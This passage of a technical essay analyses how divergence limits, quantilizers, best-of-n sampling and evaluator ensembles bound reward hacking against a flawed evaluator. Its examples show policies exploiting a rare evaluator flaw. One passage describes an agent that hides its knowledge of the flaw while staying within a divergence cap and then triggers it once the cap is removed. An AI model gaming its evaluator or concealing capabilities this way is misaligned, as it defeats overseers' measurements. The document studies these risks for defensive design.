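The expected cost of using the top 10% is thus at most 10 times that of the base policy, and for the top 1% at most 100 times. If c is 1 for an output in the failure event and 0 otherwise, the failure probability is at most p/f. In the twenty-feature example with f = 0.1, this bound is 9.5 in a million, even if the flawed answers outrank every honest one.

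If c is instead the amount by which the evaluator overrates an output, the average overestimate can grow by a factor of at most 1/f. Heavy-tailed errors can inflate the average score without limit under any KL budget, but they can't here if their average under the base policy is finite.

No weaker restriction gives the same guarantee, because if a policy made some output more than 1/f times as likely as the base policy does, a cost concentrated on that output would break the inequality. Under this restriction, a policy gets the highest average proxy score by making the top-ranked outputs 1/f times as likely, which is what a quantilizer does. A KL penalty can leave this ratio large even when the KL divergence is small. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy in the earlier example has a KL divergence of only 0.18 nats from the base policy, but a max divergence of about 10 nats.

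MIRI also uses the property to answer the objection that an agent settling for a good-enough score might build a maximizer to do the work. A quantilizer will rarely do this if the base policy rarely does.

The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to draw N outputs from the base policy and pick one at random from the best f·N. The limit p/f still holds exactly. On average N·p of the draws are failures, and each draw has at most a 1/(f·N) chance of being the one picked. (Best-of-n sampling is the case where the top group contains a single draw, so its max divergence is at most ln n.)

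A quantilizer can be practical when the fraction f is moderate, since anyone can draw a hundred answers and pick from the best ten. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a discussion forum, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is too pessimistic for moderate f but fits better when f is tiny, because the number of draws grows as 1/f. Training a model to act like a quantilizer would avoid these draws, but a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, describes how to do so as an open problem.

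### When the guarantee is weak

The guarantee is relative to the base policy, so it helps little if the base policy is already harmful. If 10% of the base policy's outputs are failures, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 may fail every time.

A base policy can also have a high expected harm that nobody notices because equally large benefits offset it. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 100 units of good and the other half do 100 units of harm, through side effects that the proxy score ignores. The base policy then has an average effect of zero. But the top 10% of actions by proxy score could all be harmful, and a quantilizer that samples from them would do 100 units of harm. MIRI reports that Taylor identified this weakness herself.

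Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes the condition precise. He splits true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the designer left out. The designer knows only that the hidden part is not too negative on average in human demonstrations, which serve as the base policy. Suppose that average is at least −1. If the hidden part can never be positive, it averages at least −10 in the top tenth. If it can be as high as +5, its average in the top tenth could be as low as −55, because +5 on the other nine tenths would bring the overall average up to −1. If it has no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee.

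When the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper limit, either pure imitation or pure maximization has a better guarantee than any quantilizer with f between 0 and 1. With no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Quantilization is therefore suited to evaluators that overrate bad outputs, as in reward hacking, and less suited to evaluators that overlook large benefits.

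Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an agent could game. In a driving task, the proxy rewarded being far to the right instead of reaching the finish. In a walking task, it rewarded leaning forward. In a pinball game, the proxy was the ordinary score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true score subtracted a penalty for doing this. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. Agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed all three tasks and had lower true scores than the quantilizers.

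Pure imitation was harder to beat. In the walking task, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger fractions did not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task in which the hidden part could not be positive, so the theory gave a guarantee only there. Carey points out that the networks only approximate a quantilizer and learn from a sample of the base distribution, so the guarantee doesn't hold exactly for them. The experiments support the claim that staying near human behavior is safer than maximizing a flawed proxy, but they provide little evidence that selecting the top fraction improves on plain imitation.

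The base policy matters as much as f. An imitator might assign probability 0.001 to an action that the person it imitates would never take. With f = 0.001, a quantilizer based on this imitator could take that action every time.

Repeated choices also weaken the limit, because the factors multiply. Suppose a model chooses the twenty features one at a time, and at each step the evaluator prefers the option that matches the flaw. A quantilizer with f = 1/2 at each step makes the preferred option twice as likely. After twenty steps, the flaw is 2^20 times as likely and is certain to appear. A quantilizer with the same f applied once to whole answers would at most double the failure probability.

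For long tasks, a developer has to set the fraction for the whole task, by sampling and comparing complete attempts. A limit per step is enough if the steps are independent and the total harm is the sum of the harms from each step, because each step's expected harm, and therefore the total, grows by a factor of at most 1/f. A limit per step doesn't protect against a flaw that requires a combination of choices across steps.

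### A limit of 1 nat under different divergences

Between KL divergence and max divergence lies a family of intermediate measures, the Rényi divergences. For an order a greater than 1, the definition is

D_a(π‖π₀) = (1/(a − 1)) · ln Σ π(y)^a · π₀(y)^(1−a).

A higher order gives more weight to outputs with large ratios. As the order a approaches 1, the formula approaches KL divergence, and as a goes to infinity, it approaches max divergence. At order 2, it is the log of the average probability ratio under the optimized policy.

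Merging outputs into coarser categories never increases a Rényi divergence, so the two-category argument for KL budgets works here too. Let q be the failure probability of the optimized policy, and suppose that D_a is at most D. Keeping only the term for failures gives

q^a · p^(1−a) ≤ e^((a−1)D),

and solving for q gives

q ≤ (p·e^D)^((a−1)/a).

At order 2 the exponent is 1/2, so the limit is the square root of p·e^D. As a grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the limit approaches p·e^D, which is the limit for max divergence.

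The next table shows how much the choice of divergence matters when the limit is 1 nat. The second column applies to the twenty-feature flaw. The last two columns show how far a policy could raise the rate of honest full marks if the base policy earns them in 30% or 1% of its answers.

| Measure limited to 1 nat | Limit on failure probability | Highest honest success rate, from 30% | Highest honest success rate, from 1% |
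|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 9.5% | 96% | 36% |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 0.16% | 90% | 14% |
| Max divergence | 2.6 in a million | 82% | 2.7% |

The order-2 limit on failures is slightly loose because the derivation leaves out the ordinary outputs. The exact worst case is 0.13%. At order 10, the formula gives 9.4 in a million, already close to the result for max divergence. The formula is of little use near order 1. At order 1.1 it gives 31%, but the KL limit of 9.5% also applies there because Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises.

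For a task that the base policy often solves, the stricter measures make failure far less likely with little loss of performance. For a task that it solves once in a hundred attempts, a max divergence of 1 nat is a severe limit. But a developer could relax the limit to 3.6 nats, which permits the same 36% success rate as 1 nat of KL. The failure probability would then be at most 34 in a million, compared with 9.5% under the KL budget. A limit on max divergence is therefore much better than a KL budget at letting good answers become common without also letting very rare ones become common.

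Max divergence is hard to measure because the output with the largest ratio may never appear in the developer's sample. To rely on a limit, the developer needs a method that guarantees it by construction, such as sampling from the top fraction.

### The same quantities in security proofs

Cryptographers use these divergences to work out how much an attacker can gain when a real system can't exactly match the idealized one in a proof. For instance, the proof may assume that a program draws random numbers from an exact bell-shaped distribution, but the real program has rounding errors.

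Kirchner and Fouque (2015), in *An Improved BKW Algorithm for LWE with Applications to Cryptography and Lattices*, state a standard answer, which they credit to earlier work. Suppose that an algorithm receives m samples, all from distribution P or all from distribution Q, and outputs one bit. The probability that it outputs 1 differs between the two cases by at most

√(m · KL(P‖Q)/2).

The KL divergence of m samples together is m times that of one sample. Pinsker's inequality converts this total into a limit on how well any observer can tell the cases apart, regardless of computing power.

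If a sampler gets every probability right to within one part in 2^20 (about a million), a companion result in the same paper limits the KL divergence to at most 2^-39, or about two trillionths of a nat. An attacker who sees 2^20 samples can then improve its chance of success by at most about 0.001. A simpler argument, which adds up the total variation distance over the samples, only limits the improvement to 0.5. Cryptographers use KL divergence here because it is roughly the square of the relative error, so it is very small when the two distributions are close.

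Rényi divergence is useful when the probability of a successful attack has to stay tiny. *Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to FALCON and Ring Signatures* (Beckmann and Majenz, 2026) discusses Falcon, a lattice-based digital signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST selected to withstand quantum computers. The total variation distance between Falcon's sampler and the ideal one is about 2^-34. This is far too large for a proof that adds the distance to the attacker's success probability, because even one sample would add about 2^-34 to a bound that may need to be as small as 2^-128.

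Falcon's existing proof uses Rényi divergence instead, because it gives a multiplicative limit. Beckmann and Majenz state the same inequality as above, with the real sampler in place of the optimized policy and the ideal sampler in place of the base policy. Over m queries, the factor e^D becomes e^(mD). Suppose this total factor is 2 at order 64, and an attacker would forge a signature with probability 2^-128 if the sampler were ideal. With the real sampler, the probability is at most (2·2^-128)^(63/64), or about 2^-125, so the proof loses only about three bits of security.

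The inequality assumes that the attacker queries one input at a time. Beckmann and Majenz construct a counterexample for attackers who can query in quantum superposition. An event with constant probability under one distribution can have a probability of about 2^-n under the other. The attack's designer chooses n, so no fixed factor can bound the ratio. They prove Falcon secure against such attackers by replacing only the values used in signing, where the inequality still applies.

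Max divergence appears in the theory of imperfect cryptographic keys. Ideally, a k-bit key takes each of its 2^k values with equal probability. A key's min-entropy is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of its most likely value. If a key is missing d bits, so that its min-entropy is k − d, then no value is more than 2^d times as likely as under the uniform distribution, and the key's max divergence from uniform is at most d·ln 2 nats.

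*Overcoming Weak Expectations* (Dodis and Yu, 2012) shows that, for any non-negative function of the key, the average over a key missing d bits is at most 2^d times the average over a perfect key. The proof is the same one-line argument as the quantilizer's, with f = 2^-d. The function can be an attacker's probability of success for a given key. So if no attacker within certain limits on time and queries can forge a message with probability above ε when the key is perfect, none within the same limits can do so with probability above 2^d·ε when d bits are missing. In one of the paper's examples, a message authentication code, an attacker's chance of forging a message is 2^-64 with a perfect 128-bit key and at most 2^-44 with one that lacks 20 bits.

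This result covers only unpredictability applications, in which the attacker has to produce something hard to guess. It can fail completely for encryption, where the attacker tries to tell two messages apart. In a one-time pad, the sender combines each bit of the message with a random bit of the key, and the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message. If the first bit of the key is always 0, only one bit of entropy is missing, but anyone can distinguish two messages that differ in their first bit by reading the first bit of the ciphertext. When the key is random, this strategy is right for half of all keys and wrong for the other half, so its successes and failures cancel out, but they no longer do when the first bit is fixed. A quantilizer fails in the same way when its base policy's large harms and large benefits cancel out.

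Dodis and Yu use order 2 to recover a guarantee for some forms of encryption. They limit the attacker's average advantage by a square root that involves the average of its squared advantage over perfect keys. Squared advantages can't cancel each other out, and for many encryption schemes ordinary security already implies that their average is small. The resulting limit has the form √(2^d·ε), like the order-2 limit on failures. Skorski's *Optimal Overcoming Weak Expectations* (2017) later showed that, for this class of applications, a version of the order-2 condition that ignores very unlikely events is sufficient and essentially necessary.

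### Where the analogy breaks down

The inequalities are the same, but the divergence has a different role. In the proofs about samplers, it describes the sampler that the honest party runs. The attacker sees the sampler's output, and the security definition separately limits the attacker's time and queries. For an optimizing agent, the divergence is between the agent's behavior and its starting point, and the proposal is to limit the agent by capping this divergence. Cryptographers don't measure an attacker's strength this way. An attacker within the time and query limits may behave in any way, however unlike an ordinary user.

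The KL divergences also differ greatly in size. A cryptographic sampler may be 2^-39 nats from its ideal, while an optimized policy may be several nats from its base policy. For a single output and a divergence of 1 nat, the bound √(m·KL/2) allows the failure probability to rise by up to 0.71. From 2 nats upward, it places no limit on the rise. Tools that work well for nearly identical distributions are therefore of little help with optimized policies, and only the multiplicative limits carry over.

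Weak keys are a closer parallel because they can lack many bits, but the tolerable loss depends on the starting probability. With 20 bits missing (13.9 nats), the message authentication code still has a forgery probability of at most 2^-44, while the same max divergence allows the twenty-feature flaw to appear every time. A cryptographer who expects to lose 20 bits can choose a longer key, but the developer of an evaluator has no such parameter to adjust, because p depends on which mistakes the evaluator makes and how often the base policy triggers them.

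Dodis and Yu include partly leaked secrets among their imperfect keys, and max divergence has a natural interpretation as leaked information. In the twenty-feature game, a searcher who learns d of the twenty correct features and guesses the rest wins on its first attempt with probability 2^d·2^-20. A max-divergence limit of d·ln 2 nats permits at most the same probability. By this measure, a limit of 1 nat corresponds to about 1.4 bits of leaked information, while the worst policy under a 1-nat KL budget does as well as a searcher who knows 16.6 bits.

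However, the limit restricts what the agent does, not what it knows. An agent that knows the entire pattern can keep its max divergence within 1 nat by triggering the flaw in no more than 2.6 answers per million. If someone later removes the limit, the agent can trigger the flaw on its first attempt, without another query to the evaluator.

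## Counting samples: best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent samples and keeps the one with the highest score. The number of draws alone bounds the max divergence. The method gives two guarantees, both with short proofs.

Best-of-n sampling makes no output more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. It can return an output y only if at least one of the n draws is y. Each draw is y with probability π₀(y), and the probability that at least one of n events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Best-of-n therefore returns y with probability at most n·π₀(y), so its max divergence from π₀ is at most ln n.

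The second guarantee concerns the failure event. All n draws avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, and best-of-n can't return a failure that it never drew. The failure probability is therefore at most

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n·p.

The left side is exact if the evaluator ranks every failure above every other output. In that case, the failure probability in the twenty-feature example is about 0.1% with a thousand draws and reaches 50% at about 727,000 draws.

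Both guarantees hold for any rule that returns one of the n draws, even a rule designed with knowledge of the flaw and given unlimited computing power, because neither proof depends on how the evaluator ranks the draws. In this respect, n resembles the query limit on a query-bounded adversary.

The actual risk can be much lower than the limit n·p. Suppose flawed answers can only tie with honest ones for full marks, and best-of-n breaks ties at random. Flawed answers then make up the same share of full-mark winners as of full-mark answers from the base policy. The same is true at the optimum of a KL-penalized objective. The limit matters when flawed answers outscore honest ones or when honest answers rarely get full marks.

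### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Suppose that no two outputs have the same score and that each output is very unlikely. Let u be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below a given output y. To return y, best-of-n must draw it once and draw lower-scoring outputs the other n − 1 times. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* shows that best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by n·u^(n−1). Under best-of-6, an output at the top of the ranking becomes six times as likely, while one in the middle becomes about a fifth as likely.

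KL divergence is the average log of this ratio, ln n + (n − 1)·ln u, over the outputs that best-of-n returns. For those outputs, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Several papers, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and an evaluator that prefers 1. More draws make 1 almost certain to be selected. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the actual KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), which is its value when the output is always 1.

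The formula is accurate when best-of-n is unlikely to draw the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base policy's most likely output. For best-of-6, the error is below 0.01 nats if no output has a probability above about one in 6,000. For best-of-60,000, the limit falls to about 1.4 in a trillion. Long free-form answers can stay below that limit, but short ones often cannot.

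*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper bound to evaluators that give many outputs the same score. Such ties can greatly change the KL divergence without changing the risk, so the sample count predicts the risk in cases where the KL divergence doesn't. If the evaluator gives 1 to a flawed answer and 0 to everything else, best-of-60,000 triggers the twenty-feature flaw with probability 5.6%, and its KL divergence is 0.56 nats. If the evaluator instead gives every answer a different score, with the flawed ones on top, the failure probability is still 5.6%, but the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

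Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergence of best-of-n. For an order a above 1,

D_a ≤ (1/(a − 1)) · ln( n^a / (a(n − 1) + 1) ).

As a approaches 1, the right side approaches the KL formula, and as a grows it approaches ln n. For best-of-6, the bound is 0.96 nats for KL divergence, 1.19 at order 2 and 1.79 for max divergence. For best-of-60,000, the bounds are 10.0, 10.3 and 11.0. The KL and max divergence bounds never differ by more than 1 nat.

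For rare failures, the direct bound n·p is much tighter than the bounds from these intermediate orders. The order-2 bound on the failure probability of best-of-6 is 0.18%, about 300 times the true maximum.

### Equal KL divergence, unequal strength

The table compares best-of-n with the worst policies under KL budgets of about the same size.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Max divergence (nats) | Probability of the twenty-feature failure |
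|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-6 | at most 0.96 | at most 1.8 | at most 6 in a million |
| Worst policy within 1 nat | 1 | 11.5 | 9.5% |
| Best-of-60,000 | at most 10.0 | at most 11.0 | at most 5.6% |
| Worst policy within 10 nats | 10 | 13.6 | 76% |

At about 1 nat, the worst-case policy is more than 16,000 times as likely to trigger the flaw as best-of-n. It also triggers the flaw more often than best-of-60,000, which may have ten times its KL divergence. To match the two worst-case policies, best-of-n would need about 104,000 and 1.5 million draws.

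Best-of-6 and the worst policy within 1 nat differ in which outputs they make more likely. Best-of-6 shifts probability toward higher scores across the whole ranking, and a draw from it outscores a fresh draw from the base policy in six of seven comparisons (86%). According to *BoNBoN Alignment*, no policy with the same KL divergence can improve on best-of-n's win rate by as much as one percentage point. The worst policy within 1 nat wins only about 55% of such comparisons, because nine-tenths of its answers are ordinary and the rest show the flaw. A developer cannot tell from a KL estimate alone which of the two policies a training run has produced.

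### The fitted curves of 2022

KL divergence became the usual scale for comparing optimization methods partly through the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, treated its score as the true quality, and optimized against proxy reward models trained on its judgments. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in true quality with one curve for best-of-n,

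R(d) = d·(α − β·d),

and another for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d).

The coefficients α and β have different values for the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall, with the best-of-n curve peaking at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that the coefficients change smoothly with the number of parameters in the reward model. The amount of preference data had a less regular effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper found no explicit law for it.

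Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n in these experiments, probably because best-of-n's KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching 7 nats takes about 3,000 draws per answer, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this constraint. It changes the model's parameters step by step, and the policy can drift in ways that add to the KL divergence without affecting the score. According to one reply in the online discussion of the paper, KL was used mostly because earlier work had used it.

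Later work found the same rise and fall in quality but could not confirm the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The reinforcement learning curve fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. All of these curves describe average quality, so a one-in-a-million failure would not show up in them.

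Mroueh explains the initial square-root growth. If the base policy's proxy scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance σ², then no policy can raise the average score by more than √(2σ²·KL). With σ = 1, the limit for best-of-6 is 1.38, and the actual gain for normally distributed scores is 1.27. The limit depends only on the tails of the scores and the KL divergence from the base policy, so a better optimization algorithm can't exceed it.

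### Where true quality peaks

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyzed the rise and fall mathematically in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which more selection lowers true quality, even though the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-n, the threshold is the value of n that maximizes true quality. They proved that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

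The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose that answers are good if their proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-3 then returns a good answer 61% of the time, best-of-45 only 5% of the time, and best-of-1,000 63% of the time, so quality changes direction twice as n grows. The conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. An evaluator reliable for ordinary answers and wrong only at the very top meets this condition, but one with several kinds of error may not. A developer who sees quality fall, or rise, over a range of n should be careful about extrapolating beyond that range.

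The hacking threshold also depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose that in the twenty-feature example true quality rises evenly with the proxy score from 0 to 1, except that flawed answers get the highest score and have a true quality of 0. Average true quality then peaks at about n = 1,024, or 1/√p, where the failure probability is about 0.1%, a thousand times its base value. If a flawed answer instead does 10,000 times as much harm as a perfect answer does good, the peak moves to n = 9.

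Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the threshold from outputs that have both proxy and true scores. It can't account for a flaw that doesn't appear in those outputs, and a flaw that occurs in one output in a million usually won't appear.

They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. Its largest probability ratio is μ + 1, which is also the average number of draws.

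### Coverage

A small n protects against the evaluator's errors but may miss good answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze this tradeoff in terms of regret, the loss in true quality when the selected answer is compared with one from a good reference policy. Two quantities determine how small the regret can be: the evaluator's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs, ε², and the coverage, C. Coverage is the average ratio of the reference policy's probability to the base policy's, taken over the reference policy's outputs. A high C means that the base policy rarely produces the answers that the reference policy favors.

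For best-of-n with a sufficiently large n, the regret is at most roughly

C/n + √(n·ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term follows from the n-fold limit. If no output becomes more than n times as likely, the mean squared error can grow by a factor of at most n, and the average error is never larger than the square root of the mean squared error.

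In the twenty-feature example, with an error of 1 on flawed answers and 0 on all others, ε² is 2^-20. At n = 1,024 the second term is 3.1%, while the actual failure probability is 0.1%. The bound is loose here because it must hold for every error pattern with the same mean square, including some for which regret grows as √n·ε, up to logarithmic factors.

With the best choice of n, best-of-n's regret is about ε^(2/3), while the theoretical minimum for any method is proportional to ε. If ε is near 0.001, these are about 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n reaches the better rate if the reference policy has a limited max divergence from the base policy. For instance, if the reference policy makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as the base policy does, several hundred draws are enough to compete with it.

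Huang and colleagues propose another selection method that penalizes chi-squared divergence, the measure that Huang, Zhan and colleagues had recommended for training. The method draws n outputs and uses their scores to compute a cutoff. It then goes through a second set of draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and returns the first accepted output. A separate parameter limits the largest probability ratio, so increasing n makes the procedure more accurate without making selection more extreme. In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

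Sriraman and Block (2026) reassess this result in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block is an author of both papers. The newer one argues that developers usually learn about quality from pairwise comparisons, so they should measure an optimized policy by its win rate instead of its average true reward. It measures the evaluator's error similarly, by how often the evaluator picks the wrong winner between two draws from the base policy. On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The paper also observes that well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the more complicated method in the 2025 experiments.

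Best-of-n still deteriorates when n is too large, because the evaluator-error part of the bound grows roughly in proportion to n. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block pick at random from the top n/M draws, the sampling version of a quantilizer with f = 1/M. The risk then depends on M, and n affects only the precision.

The reassessment is convincing for chat assistants, where a bad answer loses one comparison. It is less relevant to rare and severe failures, because a win rate counts a catastrophic answer as a single loss. According to the reassessment, the rare outputs with extreme rewards that drive the earlier lower bounds barely affect the win rate. Average harm is the better measure for such failures, and the 2025 analysis applies to them.

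### Penalizing unusual answers

Limiting the probability ratio treats all high-scoring outputs alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unlike the reward model's usual input. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they use its prediction error to measure uncertainty. They subtract a multiple of this error from each answer's proxy score before choosing an answer. Researchers call this pessimism because it assumes the worst where the reward model is uncertain.

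The experiments used the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the base policy, the open reward model OASST as the evaluator, and a predictor trained only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
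| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks. On the two that the predictor had not trained on, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, which suggests that the reward model was a poor guide there. The first column also shows that as few as 512 draws can defeat an evaluator, reducing accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, by nine-tenths from its peak. Errors that do this much damage at n = 512 must be far more common than one in a million.

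A penalty on unusual answers works only if exploits look unusual. In the twenty-feature example, each feature is ordinary and only the combination triggers the flaw, so the predictor might well assign a low error to a flawed answer. The theoretical guarantee covers only a simplified linear model, so it doesn't settle whether the penalty would work here.

### Averaging several evaluators

A developer can also score each candidate with several evaluators and average the results. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much error remains for best-of-n to exploit. If each of J judges has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the average of their errors has variance

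v = σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J).

With four judges and a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.625σ². Adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5σ², because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal these errors either, because judges that all give the flaw full marks agree perfectly. A developer needs an outside measure of quality to detect the problem.

The main theorem assumes that the averaged errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning large errors are no more likely than under a bell curve of variance v. The probability that one candidate's error exceeds t is then at most e^(−t²/2v), and the probability that at least one of n candidates' errors does is at most n times that. The average overstatement of the winner's quality is therefore at most √(2v·ln n), apart from any bias that affects all answers to a prompt equally. On average, the winner's true quality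 falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount. For the four judges, with σ = 1, going from 32 candidates to 60,000 raises the limit on overstatement only from 2.1 to 3.7.

This is much slower than the √n growth in the coverage analysis because of the assumption about tails. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that knowing the variance of the errors is not enough to justify that assumption. For the twenty-feature flaw, the smallest v that satisfies it is about 0.036, or about 38,000 times the actual variance. The theorem then limits best-of-6's average overstatement to 0.36, while the direct limit n·p gives 6 in a million. The √(log n) bound is therefore nearly useless for an evaluator with one rare, large error, though it is informative about evaluators with many small errors.

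In simulations with normally distributed errors, none of 120 combinations of judges, correlations and sample counts exceeded the bounds. This checks the calculations, but not whether real judges behave like the simulated ones. The test with real judges used 320 GSM8K prompts and up to 32 candidates for each from a small language model. On the 120 prompts reserved for testing, a panel of five judges selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and overstated quality less. More complicated ways of combining the scores did not clearly improve on the plain average. In a separate test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

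The paper also derives a certificate that replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a known range of scores. On the real data, it was valid but too loose to be useful. With 80 pairs of answers to estimate the error variance, every limit reached the maximum possible value. The paper estimates that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

### When n is misleading

The limit n·p holds even for dependent draws, provided that each draw on its own follows the base policy. The slightly lower limit 1 − (1 − p)^n requires independence. Suppose a searcher starts at a random pattern of the twenty features and works through the rest in a fixed order without repeats. Each candidate is equally likely to have any pattern, as under the base policy, but 2^20 candidates are certain to include the flaw. The same number of independent draws includes it only 63% of the time. For a few thousand draws,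 the difference between the two limits is negligible.

Dependence between draws is dangerous when selecting partway through an answer changes what comes next, as with a quantilizer applied at every step. If the evaluator scores the matching option higher for each of the twenty features, and the developer draws four options per feature and keeps the best, each feature matches with probability 15/16, and the whole pattern appears in 28% of answers. This procedure uses 80 draws per answer, but best-of-80 on complete answers would trigger the flaw at most 76 times in a million. Selection in blocks is an existing technique, and Beirami and colleagues note that it generally achieves a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with a tenth of the samples per selection. An agent that revises its candidates in response to earlier scores departs even further from independent draws, and neither guarantee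 covers it.

The sample count also measures optimization only relative to the base policy the developer samples from. Huang and colleagues note that, in practice, this policy may already have been trained on human feedback. If that training raised the probability of a flaw from one in a million to one in a thousand, best-of-100 can trigger the flaw up to 9.5% of the time. If the developer sampled from the original model instead, the limit would be about 1 in 10,000.

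Sample counts also multiply across repeated rounds of selection and training. Beirami and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 2 trained the model on the winners of best-of-n sampling. If a model learns to reproduce best-of-10 exactly, then best-of-10 from the new model has the same distribution as best-of-100 from the old one. After six such rounds, an operator who counts samples only at the time of use would record a single draw as n = 1, but that draw is equivalent to best-of-1,000,000 from the original model and can trigger the twenty-feature flaw with probability 61%.

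## Counting evaluator queries and feedback bits

The guarantees for best-of-n sampling don't cover adaptive search, in which later candidates depend on feedback on earlier ones. How much the searcher gains from adapting depends on what it can learn from the evaluator's scores.

Suppose the score in the twenty-feature example goes up by one point for every feature that matches the pattern. The searcher submits an answer, notes its score and changes one feature at a time. If the score rises, the new setting is right, and if it falls, the old one was. After nineteen changes the searcher knows nineteen features, and the score of the original answer shows whether the last one matched. The searcher therefore learns the whole pattern in twenty queries. Best-of-n draws its samples independently, so it can't use earlier scores to choose later answers and still needs about 727,000 draws for an even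 chance of triggering the flaw.

Now suppose that the score changes only when all twenty features match, as in the security game. According to the survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), the best strategy is to test the possibilities in random order without repeats, which takes (|S| + 1)/2 queries on average, where |S| is the number of possibilities. For the twenty-feature flaw this is about 524,000, half the number that independent draws need on average.

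The table also includes two intermediate cases, where the score rises only when a whole group of features matches. It assumes a simple search that solves one group at a time.

| The score rises with each matching | Adaptive search, average queries | Independent sampling, average draws |
|---|---|---|
| single feature | 20 | 1,050,000 |
| group of five | about 60 | 1,050,000 |
| group of ten | about 1,000 | 1,050,000 |
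| set of all twenty | 524,000 | 1,050,000 |

In all four rows, the searcher ends up with a policy that always triggers the flaw. If the outputs that trigger it keep their relative probabilities from the base policy, the KL divergence from the base policy is 13.9 nats in every row. You therefore can't tell from the KL divergence whether the search took twenty queries or half a million.

The score that counts single features can be maximized with fewer than twenty queries. According to *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021), the best possible search over n features needs a number of queries proportional to n/log n, although the algorithm that achieves this is highly artificial. Most classic evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes and keep the improvements, need a number proportional to n·log n or more. A query count is therefore hard to interpret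 without knowing how much information the searcher can get from each response.

### Feedback bits

The capacity of a response, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of responses the evaluator could have given. A yes or no has a capacity of 1 bit, a score from 0 to 20 has 4.4 bits, and a 64-bit number has 64 bits. The number of feedback bits, k, is the sum of these capacities over all queries.

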